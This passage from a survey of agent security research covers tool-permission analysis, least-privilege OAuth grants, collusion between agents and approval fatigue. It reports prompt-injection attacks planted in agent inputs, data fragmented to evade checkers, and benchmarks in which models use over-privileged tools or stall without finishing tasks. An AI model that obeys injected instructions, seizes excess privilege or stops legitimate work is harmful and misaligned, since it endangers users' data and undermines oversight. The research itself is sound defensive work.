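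### Results on 5,399 agent programs

Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 public projects from GitHub. It reported 4,357 findings in 238 of them (4.4%). The most common risk was sending something outside the system, in 129 projects, followed by file access in 74, database queries in 42 and running commands or code in 41. Some projects had more than one of these risks. The median analysis took 14 seconds, so a developer could run it after every change.

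The share of projects with findings ranged from 1.1% for the CrewAI framework to 18.5% for LlamaIndex. CrewAI programs may be safer, or AgentFlow may detect less of what they do, since it has rules for only 15 CrewAI features, compared with 48 for OpenAI's framework.

The researchers checked 100 findings by hand and judged 73 correct. In 25 of the 27 false positives, AgentFlow had traced the data correctly but overestimated what the tool could do. Thirteen of these tools read local files without changing them, seven made read-only database queries and five were restricted calculators. For an analyst assigning capability tags, flagging the 20 read-only tools is hardly an error, because a tool that only reads a customer database can still supply the private data in a leak.

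A check of 100 agents that had powerful tools but no findings turned up nine risks that AgentFlow had missed. The causes included custom command wrappers and tools that the program attached while running. A clean result from AgentFlow is useful evidence, but an agent with powerful tools still deserves a manual review.

### Checking that approval covers every route

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that represents the workflow of an agent built in any of four frameworks as a graph of steps, such as model calls, tool calls and human reviews. To test whether the agent can reach a sensitive tool without approval, the program deletes every human step from the graph and searches from the start. If the search still reaches the tool, the program can show the developer a route that avoids approval.

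An agent might send ordinary replies to a person for review but send urgent ones immediately. Its workflow would pass a check that only requires a human step to exist. It would fail the stricter check, because the search still reaches the email tool through the urgent route when the human step is deleted. The search visits each step and connection at most once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. Agentproof's structural checks took about 105 milliseconds in total on a graph of 5,000 steps.

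Ten of the 18 workflows in the evaluation had no human step, and five had structural faults such as dead ends. Xavier and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves and included known mistakes, so the results show that the checks work but don't measure how common these problems are. They also accept that some of the ten, such as low-risk internal tasks, may not need a reviewer.

Agentproof can give the wrong answer if it misidentifies which steps are human approvals. For LangGraph, one of the four frameworks, it looks for the word "human" in the step's name. It would miss an approval step named `manager_signoff` and raise a false alarm. It could also mistake a step named `human_resources_lookup` for an approval, which is more serious because an unprotected route would then look safe. Even a correctly placed approval step depends on the reviewer's judgment.

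A small example in the evaluation shows why searching the graph can be better than sampling runs. One rule required human review after the agent drafted an email. Ten random simulated runs of one workflow all missed the route that broke this rule, but the graph search found it.

### Watching a tool run

SandScope instead runs servers and records what they do. In *MCP-SandboxScan*, Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) place unique marker strings in files, environment variables (settings that often contain passwords and access keys) and tool-call arguments. SandScope then calls the tools and looks for those strings in the text returned to the model. If a marker from a file or an environment variable appears there, the tool should get the private data tag, regardless of its description.

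The researchers completed a basic run for 35 of 100 popular repositories. Most of the others failed to build or start. In a second pass with more tool calls, 33 of the 35 ran again, and 12 of those returned at least one marker, with 60 instances in total. In one repository, a tool returned the marker from an environment variable, where a real installation might keep an access key. In another, the server only repeated a made-up name from the request in an error message, which is harmless by itself, so 12 of 33 is not the share of servers that leak secrets.

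SandScope also compared what each repository's tools claimed to do with signs of network activity during the run.

| | Network activity observed | None observed |
|---|---|---|
| Tools declare that they may contact outside services | 5 | 14 |
| No such declaration | 4 | 10 |

The 14 repositories in the top right should keep their egress tags, like the tools that failed their tests in the census. The four in the bottom left are more informative. In one, a desktop configuration tool tried to connect to an outside address, although nothing in the recovered descriptions suggested that it used the network. Code analysis might have found this connection too, but running the tool gives direct evidence without requiring anyone to understand the code.

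### Matching effects to preconditions

An analyst who knows what each tool does must still work out which tools can follow one another. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, links two tools when an effect of one meets a precondition of the other. For example, a tool that creates a document links to a tool that shares documents, because sharing requires an existing document. The sharing tool also requires permission to share the document, which reading it does not grant, so reading creates no link through that requirement.

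The graph covers 914 tools from 30 simulated services and has 29,367 links, about 3.5% of all possible ordered pairs, which makes searching for long chains much more manageable. However, a link means only that one precondition can be met. The sharing tool also needs a recipient and an account with the right to share, so a chain in the graph may fail when an agent tries it. The escalation edges in the office example are stricter because they require every condition to be met at once.

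X-AgentRed uses a language model to infer tools' effects and preconditions from their descriptions, not their code, so its graph would probably have no link for the PDF converter's hidden upload. The system can correct some mistakes by running the chains. When a chain gets stuck, it revises the preconditions of the step that failed and updates the links.

### What code and test runs leave out

Analysts often don't have the code for a server that somebody else operates. In AgentFlow's example, the email tool is on a remote server, so the agent program shows that the agent may call the tool, but not what the server does with the message. Even if the supplier publishes the code, the server may be running a different version. Adam and colleagues propose remote attestation, in which special hardware proves which program a server is running, but this requires the supplier's cooperation.

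The analysis also misses any tool added to the agent afterward. AgentFlow does not cover finished products such as Claude Code, whose users can connect new MCP servers at any time. For those products, an analyst has to start from the host's current configuration. Agentproof's result likewise applies only to the workflow it checked, not to steps the agent adds while running, which some frameworks allow.

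Because the model is free to choose its next action, AgentFlow and Agentproof include routes that no real session would take. These extra routes cause false alarms, but they do not by themselves make either analysis miss a route.

A test run has the opposite weakness, since it shows only what happened with one set of inputs. SandScope's runs lacked the accounts, realistic data and long conversations that some tools need before they do anything significant. SandScope also avoids tools whose names or descriptions suggest that they write, delete or execute, because calling them could cause damage, so its results provide very little evidence about the persistent write and execution tags. SandScope can recognize a marker in some simple encodings, but not one that a tool has encrypted or summarized.

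An owner should therefore require more evidence to remove a tag than to add one. A single run that returns a planted secret is enough to add the private data tag. To remove the tag, the owner needs to show that the code cannot reach the data or that a sandbox blocks access to it.

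## Least autonomy: combinations spread over several agents

AgentFlow and Agentproof each analyse one program, but a large company may run many agents that different departments built separately. Suppose one agent can request a software release and another can approve it. Neither looks dangerous in a permission review. But if the requester also writes the evidence that the approver reads, anyone who controls the requester may be able to get a release approved.

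Christophe Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such cases from a list of permissions and a map of the company's resources, without running any agents. Security teams have long followed the principle of least privilege, under which each identity gets only the permissions its task requires. Least autonomy also limits what an agent could bring about through other agents that it can influence. (The similar term "least agency", in Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, means granting the narrowest capability that still completes the task, which is closer to least privilege.)

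### Distance on the company tree

Parisel arranges a company's resources in a tree. The root, at depth 0, is the whole company. Below it come branches, departments and teams, and at the ends are individual resources, such as a database or a queue of messages. The distance between two different resources depends on *D*, the depth of their lowest shared ancestor, which is the smallest unit that contains both:

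distance = 2⁻⁽²ᴰ⁺¹⁾

| Smallest unit containing both resources | *D* | Distance | With the highest multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole company | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One branch | 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| One department | 2 | 0.03125 | 0.0625 |

A multiplier between 1 and 2 then raises the result for sensitive resources. Each resource's multiplier depends on a label that records whether its confidentiality or integrity matters, and whether it is involved in approving or accessing things. Resources add the labels of the folders above them to their own, so an integrity-sensitive file in a confidential folder counts as both. For resources involved in approvals, the multiplier is 1.35 if only one kind of sensitivity applies and 1.5 if both do. The compositional blast radius of two actions is the distance between their resources times the larger of the two multipliers.

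Each level of the tree changes the distance by a factor of four, and the sensitivity multiplier never exceeds two, so it can't outweigh a level. Parisel chose these limits to keep the levels in order. As a result, two of the most sensitive resources in the Finance department score only 0.0625, while two notice boards in different branches score at least 0.5. Two actions on the same resource score zero, even if one reads a database and the other deletes it. Parisel lists this as a limitation and leaves a scale of operation severity to future work.

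### From meetings to links

Agents can affect each other only if they meet, which can happen in two ways. In a resource meeting, one agent can write to something the other can read, like the shared notes in the office example. The writer can affect the reader this way, but not the reverse. In a communication meeting, two agents can message each other directly, and Parisel always treats this as two-way.

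Resource meetings are easy to overlook because the agents may never exchange a message. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes poisoned memories spreading between agents this way.

Each meeting gets an influence score. For a resource meeting, the score is the largest blast radius between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. The shared resource shows only that the agents are in contact, while the score measures how far apart the rest of their permissions lie. For a communication meeting, the score takes into account all the actions of both agents. If two agents meet in both ways, the higher score is used.

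The company's security team sets a threshold, θ. In the influence graph, each node is an agent, and each score at or above θ becomes a link. An agent's effective autonomy consists of its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach along the links, much as PMapper combines the permissions of every identity a user could become.

The graph covers a fixed set of agents and permissions, so the calculation always finishes, unlike the general question that Harrison and colleagues proved undecidable. With 100 agents and 50 actions each, a computer would compare at most about 25 million pairs of actions, which is a small job.

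### Three patterns of collusion

Parisel uses "collusion" for harmful combinations that agents could carry out together, whether because they are cooperating, an attacker has taken one over, or a developer connected them carelessly. The collusion predicate is a yes-or-no test for three patterns in pairs of agents, here called A and B.

| Pattern | Direction of influence | Further condition | Risk |
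|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization composition | A can influence B | A can approve access that B would use | Whoever controls A gets both the approval and its use |
| Decision manipulation | B can influence A | A can approve access that B would use | B gets its own access approved |
| Cross-domain capability composition | A can influence B | Their effective autonomy covers two domains that policy keeps apart | One chain of agents spans, say, production systems and financial controls |

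Influence can pass through intermediate agents. The tree doesn't show which approvals unlock which resources or which domains must stay separate, so the security team has to specify both.

A system satisfies least autonomy if it passes the collusion test, every link is on a list of permitted links, and no agent's effective autonomy includes two actions with a blast radius above a fixed budget.

### Ten agents in an invented company

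Parisel illustrates the theory with a company that has ten agents and 18 resources. Its two branches are Operations, which contains the Finance, Engineering and Compliance departments, and Corporate, which contains Legal. The threshold is 0.21875, the blast radius between a Finance resource and an Engineering resource when the multiplier is 1.75 (1.75 × 0.125). Each agent has a budget of 0.5.

The agents meet only through shared queues. There are five meetings, and the table shows the pair of resources that produces each score.

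| Writer's resource | Reader's resource | Influence score | Link | Collusion pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate feed | Signing key | 0.21875 | Yes | None |
| Corporate audit package | Build attestation | 0.875 | Yes | None |
| Wire transfers | Release manifest | 0.21875 | Yes | Authorization composition |
| Market-risk report | Deployment policy | 0.21875 | Yes | Decision manipulation |
| Release decision queue | Requested release | 0.0137 | No | None |

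In the authorization composition case, a Finance agent can write wire transfers and put approvals in a signing queue. A second agent reads that queue and the release manifest, a file in Engineering. Under the company's policy, an approval in the queue unlocks the manifest, so the agent that grants the access can also influence the agent that uses it.

The decision manipulation case resembles the software release described earlier. A requesting agent writes evidence to a review queue. A deciding agent reads it and writes its decision to another queue, and that decision unlocks the release the requester wants. The requester can therefore influence the agent that decides on its request. The last row of the table covers the same two agents in the other direction, as the decision travels back.

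For all four agents in these two cases, the largest blast radius within their effective autonomy is 0.21875, less than half the budget, and their links are on the permitted list. Both cases would pass a review of each agent's reach and of each link, but they fail the collusion test.

The budget catches problems within a single agent. One agent can write audit evidence in Operations and read legal holds in Corporate, which gives it a blast radius of 0.875 and puts it over the budget.

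### What a higher threshold removes

Three of the four links score exactly 0.21875, the threshold θ. If the security team raised θ to 0.22, those three links and both collusion findings would disappear, even though every agent could still do everything it could before. The link at 0.875 would remain, and two agents would still exceed their budgets through their own permissions.

Lowering only the multiplier, from 1.75 to 1.7, would have the same effect, because the three scores would fall to 0.2125. A threshold below 0.0137 would turn the fifth meeting into a link, so the requester and decider would also match authorization composition.

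The three scores match the threshold because Parisel set it at the boundary between Finance and Engineering, and every sensitive pair across that boundary in the example has the same blast radius. Ties like this are common with the formula. *Scoring Azure permissions with metric spaces* (Parisel, 2025) used an earlier version, with a multiplier of either 1 or 2, to rank individual identities in Microsoft's cloud. *A Geometry-Grounded Data Perimeter in Azure* (Parisel, 2025) then applied that version to a sample of 1,285 identities, which fell into 21 bands of identical scores. Two of the bands contained 57% of the identities. The newer theory has seven multiplier values, which should produce more bands, but a small change in the threshold could still add or remove many links at once.

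Parisel replies that the threshold is meant to be a policy choice. A security team can list all the blast radii between its sensitive resources, pick a meaningful boundary, and record its reasons so that an auditor can check how it chose the number. This process does not show that links above the threshold are more dangerous than those below it, and there is some reason to doubt that they are. In the office example, if the shared notes and the private files belonged to one department, their score could not exceed 0.0625, so the route by which a hostile web page leaked a file would get no link.

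The Azure study compared ways of ranking identities but did not test whether high-scoring identities caused more harm. The only agent case is the invented example. Parisel leaves calibrating the threshold and assessing the precision of the results to future work.

### Ordinary approvals and two-way links

A link shows that two agents are in contact and that their permissions are far apart, but not that anything harmful can pass between them. A queue that accepts only "yes" or "no" produces the same score as one that accepts free text, although only the second could carry a prompt injection. Parisel acknowledges this and describes the graph as a screening tool whose results are reasons for a review, not proof that data flowed or that one agent commanded another.

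How useful such a screen is depends on how many harmless systems it flags, and the two approval patterns also describe ordinary approvals. A requester normally sends evidence to an approver, which is enough influence to match the decision manipulation pattern. The approver normally sends back a decision, which is enough to match authorization composition. In the example, only the low score of the returning message keeps the requester and decider from matching both patterns. Putting the link on the permitted list doesn't prevent a match, because the collusion test ignores that list.

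The warning may still be useful when the approver is a language model, because a model might obey an instruction hidden in the evidence, which a human manager is unlikely to do. A company could respond by having a person or a fixed rule make the decision and use the agent only to collect the evidence.

Communication links are likely to cause more false alarms. Suppose a coordinating agent can message 20 workers, and all the scores reach the threshold. Since the links run both ways, every worker can reach every other worker through the coordinator, so all 21 agents have the same effective autonomy. If one worker exceeds the budget, all 21 agents do. Parisel defends two-way links by arguing that a worker's reply can carry a prompt injection back to the agent that gave it the task. This attack is a real possibility, but the theory does not account for companies that filter or authenticate replies.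 The worked example has no communication meetings, so it does not show how many findings they would add.

The map can also be too small. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how harmful content can spread between organizations whose agents have no direct relationship, for example when one agent adds a tool to a public registry and others find and use it. A company can include the registry in its own tree, but it usually cannot list the outside agents that write to it, so the graph has no link between those agents and the company's own.

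### When data collects at one agent

The collusion test can miss a combination even when the company knows all the agents. Suppose a company's policy is to keep payroll and customer data apart, but a payroll agent writes summaries to one queue, a customer-service agent writes summaries to another, and a reporting agent reads both. The reporting agent then receives both kinds of data, but if the queues belong to neither domain, no pair of agents matches the cross-domain pattern. The payroll and customer-service agents can each influence the reporting agent but not each other, and the reporting agent has no direct access to either domain.

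The gap arises because effective autonomy passes authority back to the agent that influences another, while data moves forward to the agent that reads it. Bishop tracked these two kinds of transfer with separate rules. The security team can close the gap by assigning each queue to the domain whose data passes through it, but it has to think of this when it draws up the domains.

Spera proposes pooling the capabilities of a group of agents before checking for forbidden combinations, which would also catch the problem. But the result doesn't depend on whether the agents have any contact, so in a large company the check would probably flag nearly every sizeable group.

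In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) split protected records into fragments, spread these over messages, agents and shared storage, and had a later step try to use the reassembled record. When a checker examined each fragment alone, 413 of 480 prohibited actions went through, compared with none when it examined the fragments together. In both cases, 459 of 480 permitted actions succeeded.

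This strongly supports reviewing agents jointly. However, the 86% failure rate is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs, because the researchers chose fragments that would each pass the individual check. When language models wrote the messages themselves, the prohibited record was reassembled in only three of 60 cases, all with the same model, and the joint check stopped all three. The models also often failed to combine the pieces for legitimate purposes, completing the permitted action in 15 of the 60 cases.

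When Zhang and colleagues split each record among as many agents as possible, the joint checker failed to identify the record in 19 of 168 cases. Every field was still there, but the checker no longer linked the fragments that belonged together. Their checker reads what agents write, whereas Parisel works only from permissions. A permission map would not lose a record in this way, but it also could not distinguish a message containing part of a protected record from a harmless one.

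## Google and Microsoft permission catalogues and the smallest sufficient grant

A map of agents and permissions can show that an agent holds too much, but the agent's owner still has to decide what it should hold instead. Removing tools from the office assistant cleared every rule but left it unable to read mail. The usual advice is to follow least privilege and give the agent the smallest grant that is sufficient for its task. However, in the permission catalogues that Google and Microsoft publish, there isn't always one sufficient grant that is smaller than all the others.

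### OAuth scopes

Many agents reach a user's mail, calendar or files through OAuth, a standard that lets an application use an account without receiving its password. The user signs in to the service and sees which permissions, called scopes, the application is requesting. If the user agrees, the service issues an access token, which the application sends with each request. Each scope covers a set of methods, which are individual operations such as listing events or deleting a message. A read-only calendar scope lets an application list events, but the service will reject a request to delete one.

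An agent's scopes can allow more than its tools do. Even if its only mail tool reads messages, its token may still allow deletion, which matters if someone steals the token or the server adds a tool.

A method often accepts any of several scopes. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the published scopes of 517 Google APIs, the interfaces through which programs use Google's services. Of the 23,603 methods that require a scope, 46.0% accept more than one, and one method accepts any of 73. Xu also examined Microsoft Graph, which has 919 permissions and gives programs access to Microsoft 365 data such as mail and Teams messages.

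### Two scopes, neither smaller than the other

Xu counts scope *s* as no larger than scope *t* if *t* allows every method that *s* allows. A grant is sufficient if its scopes together allow every method in the task, and minimal if no sufficient grant allows only some of its methods. Two minimal grants are incomparable if each allows a method that the other does not.

Listing account summaries in Google Analytics takes a single method, and either of two scopes is minimal for it.

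| Scope | Methods allowed | Services reached |
|---|---|---|
| `analytics.readonly` | 73 | 3 |
| `analytics.edit` | 148 | 2 |

An owner would pick the first scope to allow the fewest methods, or the second to allow access to the fewest services. Most people would probably, and sensibly, choose the read-only scope, but they would be relying on their own judgment that the power to edit is worse than access to one more service, because the principle of least privilege doesn't rank the two.

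The choice is harder for an agent that needs to read project metadata in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. The `bigquery` scope allows 286 methods across 10 services, and 144 of them change something. The alternative, `cloud-platform.read-only`, allows 565 methods across 27 services. Despite its name, it includes 61 methods that change something by Xu's count, which relies mainly on the type of web request. The `bigquery` scope gives the agent more ways to make persistent writes, but `cloud-platform.read-only` may well expose more private data. The choice could reasonably depend on whether the owner is more worried about damage or leaks.

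To measure how common this is, Xu generated tasks by grouping related methods in each catalogue. No single smallest grant existed for 3.2% of the 2,822 Google tasks, or for 29.8% to 33.3% of the Graph tasks, depending on how the application signs in. These rates cover tasks that combine methods, so they do not measure how many single methods resemble the Analytics one. The rates could also differ for agents' real tasks.

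Many of these choices are easier than they look from the percentages. Xu compared the competing grants on four measures: methods allowed, methods that change something, services reached, and whether the grant includes administrative powers. The measures conflicted for 28.7% of the incomparable Google pairs. For the other 71.3%, at least one measure favoured one grant and none favoured the other, so an owner who cares about these measures has a clear choice. Conflicts were less common in Graph's two main sign-in modes, at 15.7% and 23.4%.

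A careless choice between minimal grants can allow far more than the task needs, though. For editing a message in a Teams channel, one minimal grant reaches 6 operations and another reaches 265. Microsoft rates almost every permission from 1 to 4 for privilege, but the ratings often do not help with this choice. For a task that involves listing and creating permission grants, Microsoft gives a 4 both to a permission that reaches 355 operations and to an alternative that reaches 11. In the two main modes, the ratings tied for 67.4% and 74.4% of incomparable pairs. They also tied for about 61% of pairs in which one grant was plainly larger, so much of the problem is that four levels are too few to rank 919 permissions.

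Microsoft and Google could remove many of these dilemmas by adding permissions that cover only what the competing grants have in common. Until they do, Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

### How MiniScope computes a grant

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe a system that calculates a grant for each request:

1. MiniScope reads a service's documentation to find the methods that each scope allows. It puts one scope below another in a hierarchy if the first allows only a subset of the second's methods.
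2. The agent starts with no permissions. When the user makes a request, the agent submits a plan that lists the calls it intends to make.
3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call.
4. MiniScope asks the user to approve any scope the agent lacks, for one operation, for the session or permanently.
5. A checker compares each call with the approved scopes and adds the user's real credentials only if the call passes. The agent never holds those credentials.

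For step 3, let *x*ᵥ be 1 if the solver selects scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimizes

Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

on the condition that at least one selected scope allows each planned call. By default, a scope's cost is the number of methods it allows. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a worse result. Suppose two calls each have their own scope with four methods, and a single scope with six methods covers both. Choosing call by call costs 8, while the shared scope costs 6. Such overlaps are common: in Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods appear on more than one branch of the hierarchy.

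This cost function also chooses between incomparable grants, always selecting the one with fewer methods. If it counted methods across all of Google's services, it would select `bigquery` in the earlier example, even though `bigquery` allows more than twice as many changes as the alternative. Developers can use a different cost function, but then they have to decide which risks matter most.

Counting the methods a scope allows also ignores how much data each method can reach. Google Calendar has one scope for reading only public events and another for reading only events the user owns. Each allows more methods than the general scope for reading events, so the hierarchy treats the general scope as smaller even though it covers more events. Xu's order also ignores how much data each method can reach.

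Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the agent's running time. They also gave five language models the plans and scope lists and asked each for the smallest sufficient set of scopes. The three proprietary models matched the solver in 70% to 83% of cases, and the two open models in 20% to 34%. This comparison could not reveal errors by the solver, because its answers were used as the correct ones. Some answers counted as excessive may have been minimal grants with more methods.

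When the researchers applied the solver to the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, they found that six requested more access than their tools needed.

| Connector | Methods its scopes allowed | Methods under the smallest grant |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
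| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for instance, listed only read actions but requested permission to change and delete mail. Users would have lost no features if the extra scopes had been removed, since no tool used them. These figures date from December 2025, and the companies may have changed their connectors since.

MiniScope does not stop an attack that stays within the approved scopes. If a user lets an agent send mail so it can answer a colleague, a hostile message could still redirect the reply to somebody else. The smallest sufficient grant can also break a combination rule. Meta's Email-Bot needs all three parts of the lethal trifecta for its work, so trimming unused permissions would leave the combination in place. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes narrowing the grant with a limit for each role and a classifier that estimates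 what the task needs, and also banning dangerous combinations with a separate list.

### Agents that reach for more power than they need

Unneeded permissions would matter less if agents didn't use them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, which tests whether they do. Each of its 544 scenarios gives an agent a task and six simulated tools, any of which could complete it. Three of the tools have ordinary privileges, and three have more than the task requires. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. It can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database, bypassing the company's checks.

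The ordinary tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection. The agent has five turns, and the benchmark counts a violation if the agent uses a high-privilege tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models committed this violation in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

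Tool errors account for much of this high-privilege use. GPT-5.2 picked a high-privilege tool immediately in only five scenarios, but it picked one after trying one ordinary tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. In a later experiment without tool errors, two Qwen models used high-privilege tools in only 6% and 8% of scenarios. So the 30% figure applies to agents whose tools keep failing. Real tools do fail, but agents probably use high-privilege tools much less often when their ordinary tools work.

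Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce excess privilege. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of excess privilege rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This may be because the scenarios contain no harmful requests. Training aimed at privilege worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate of excess privilege from 64.9% to 27.0%.

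### Showing models each tool's privilege

A simpler idea is to tell the model how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), running all 544 scenarios on eight models. They labelled each tool's description with a class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They compared the labels with an instruction to prefer the least privilege and retry failed tools, with both together, and with neither. As a control, they also tried labels of the same form that gave only a typical response time.

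The labels had their largest effect on Qwen3.5-397B.

| What the model received | High-privilege tool used too early | High-privilege tool used at any point | Completed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Response times | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

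Privilege labels alone halved the benchmark's main measure, but the model usually tried all three ordinary tools before using a powerful one. The benchmark doesn't count using a powerful tool as a violation once all three have been tried, even though any of them would have worked on a second call. The last column is a better guide, and it shows a gain of under three points from the labels alone. Combining the labels with the instruction raised safe completion on seven of the eight models, but for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the instruction worked better without the labels.

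These results are close to the best that labels could achieve, because the costs separated ordinary from high-privilege tools perfectly in every scenario. In a smaller test on two models, replacing 30% of the costs with random numbers kept most of the benefit. That is reassuring about honest labelling mistakes, but it also means that a model will sometimes follow a wrong label, so labels should not come from an untrusted MCP server. Even with labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B used a high-privilege tool in 39.3% of scenarios, whereas removing the tool would have reduced that rate to zero.

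Xu found something similar for permissions. When six models chose among minimal grants by name, they picked the one with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time. The rate rose to 79.9% when Xu also gave them the number of operations in each grant.

### Privileged tools under attack

None of those experiments included an attacker. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents GrantBox, an isolated environment where agents use ten real MCP servers with 122 tools for cloud systems, databases and personal data. The team used a language model to generate 100 legitimate requests and 50 malicious ones, and planted the malicious ones in what the agent read. Each malicious request, such as deleting data or disrupting cloud systems, came with a plausible excuse.

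They tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-v3, with 500 attacks per model on each of two agent designs. Attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time against ReAct agents, which choose each tool after seeing the last result, and 79.05% of the time against agents that draw up a whole plan first. Planning lowered the attack success rate for three of the models but raised it slightly for DeepSeek-v3. The plans only guided the agents, whereas MiniScope would ask the user before allowing a revised plan that needed new scopes.

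These rates are far above those for current models, and the agents had no added defences. The results also depend heavily on the test. Attacks on the GPT-5 ReAct agent succeeded 90.2% of the time, yet GPT-5 leaked nothing in 75 trials of Zhao and colleagues' file-and-email chain. An owner who had seen only the second result might have given GPT-5 access to a database that an attacker could make it delete.

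### What narrow grants cost

A narrow grant limits the damage from such attacks, but it can also stop legitimate work. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of a coding assistant that uses GitHub's MCP server. With a common type of broad token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. To summarize one repository's issues, it needs only two read-only tools in that repository. If the user limits the token to that access and then asks the assistant to fix a failing build, the assistant can't write the code it needs to, so it must either give up or ask for more access.

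It is difficult to predict which permissions a task will need. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models, asked to infer a task's permissions, omitted some that it needed and included others that it never used. An agent can also be too cautious with the tools it has. In the labelling experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of scenarios without extra guidance, mostly because it tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, which was safe but left the user's work unfinished.

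An agent that asks for permissions as it needs them avoids much of the guesswork. In 23,448 synthetic Google workflows, Xu found that taking the narrowest scope at each step produced the smallest grant for the whole workflow at least 98.8% of the time. But the requests interrupt users. When Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests with several types of user, MiniScope had to ask for confirmation in 18% to 60% of cases. The simulated user who always chose "Always allow" soon stopped getting prompts, but by then the agent held every permission it had requested.

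Surapani and colleagues argue that researchers should judge least-privilege systems by how often they wrongly refuse actions and how much they burden users, as well as by the attacks they prevent. There is no agreed way to do this.

### The 93% approval rate

People who see many prompts may stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa support this concern by reporting that users of one vendor's coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts. They don't name the vendor, but the figure comes from Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, where it appears in a single sentence with no sample size or time period. In August, Anthropic put the rate at 97%.

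If 97% of an agent's commands are safe, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them, so neither number proves that people are careless. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is better evidence because testers should have refused every planted command. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results in support of its own automatic reviewer, and the testers might have been more careful with their own projects. Still, such a steep decline suggests that adding prompts makes each prompt less useful.

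Users also turn narrow grants back into broad ones. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Users may pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections surely concerned the quality of the plan rather than its safety, but they show that users were reading the plans.

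### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a scheme that would let an agent's authority grow and shrink without a prompt each time. The agent permanently holds a small baseline. It can borrow further permissions up to a limit set by its owner, and these expire automatically. Each borrowed permission uses up a budget that refills over time:

cost per minute = *s* × Σ *h* · *w*

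The sum covers every borrowed permission. The weight *w* might be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier *s* depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination. If the owner adopts Meta's Rule of Two, *s* is 1.5 when the session has one of the three properties and 3 when it has two. The system refuses any request that would add the third, even if there is budget left.

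After the GitHub assistant has read public issues, which strangers can write, borrowing read access to the repository's code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository adds a way to send data out, so holding both uses (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. In a simulated repair of a failing build, the assistant read for six minutes, borrowed write access for another six and then returned both, using 93 units in total. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240.

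The researchers also simulated an injection with instructions to collect private code and publish it. The system blocked the public pull request. When the budget ran out, the system withdrew the agent's access to the private code, but it still blocked a second pull request because the code remained in the agent's context. The budget was a weaker defence, since the agent had gained access to eight private repositories by the time it ran out.

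The same rule would block a developer who wanted to move private code into a public project, unless the owner made an exception. The weights count one write permission as equal to three read permissions, which an owner with very sensitive data might not accept. The simulations illustrate the design with chosen numbers, and nobody has yet tested it on a working agent. Its limits would hold only if the system that keeps the budget issued every credential the agent could reach, since the agent could bypass them with an old token left in a configuration file.

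## Microsoft's run-time labels for data and tool calls

An assistant that can read outside mail, open private files and send messages breaks the leak rule even if it only answers a supplier's question about opening hours. Information-flow control lets the assistant keep all three tools. The host decides whether to allow each call based on what the assistant has read so far, rather than on which tools it has.

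### Labels that travel with the data

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a system that labels all data reaching the agent, passes those labels on to whatever the agent derives from the data, and checks them before each tool call.

A label has two parts, integrity and confidentiality. Integrity is trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an outsider could have written the data. Confidentiality is either a level, such as public or private, or a list of the people who may read the data.

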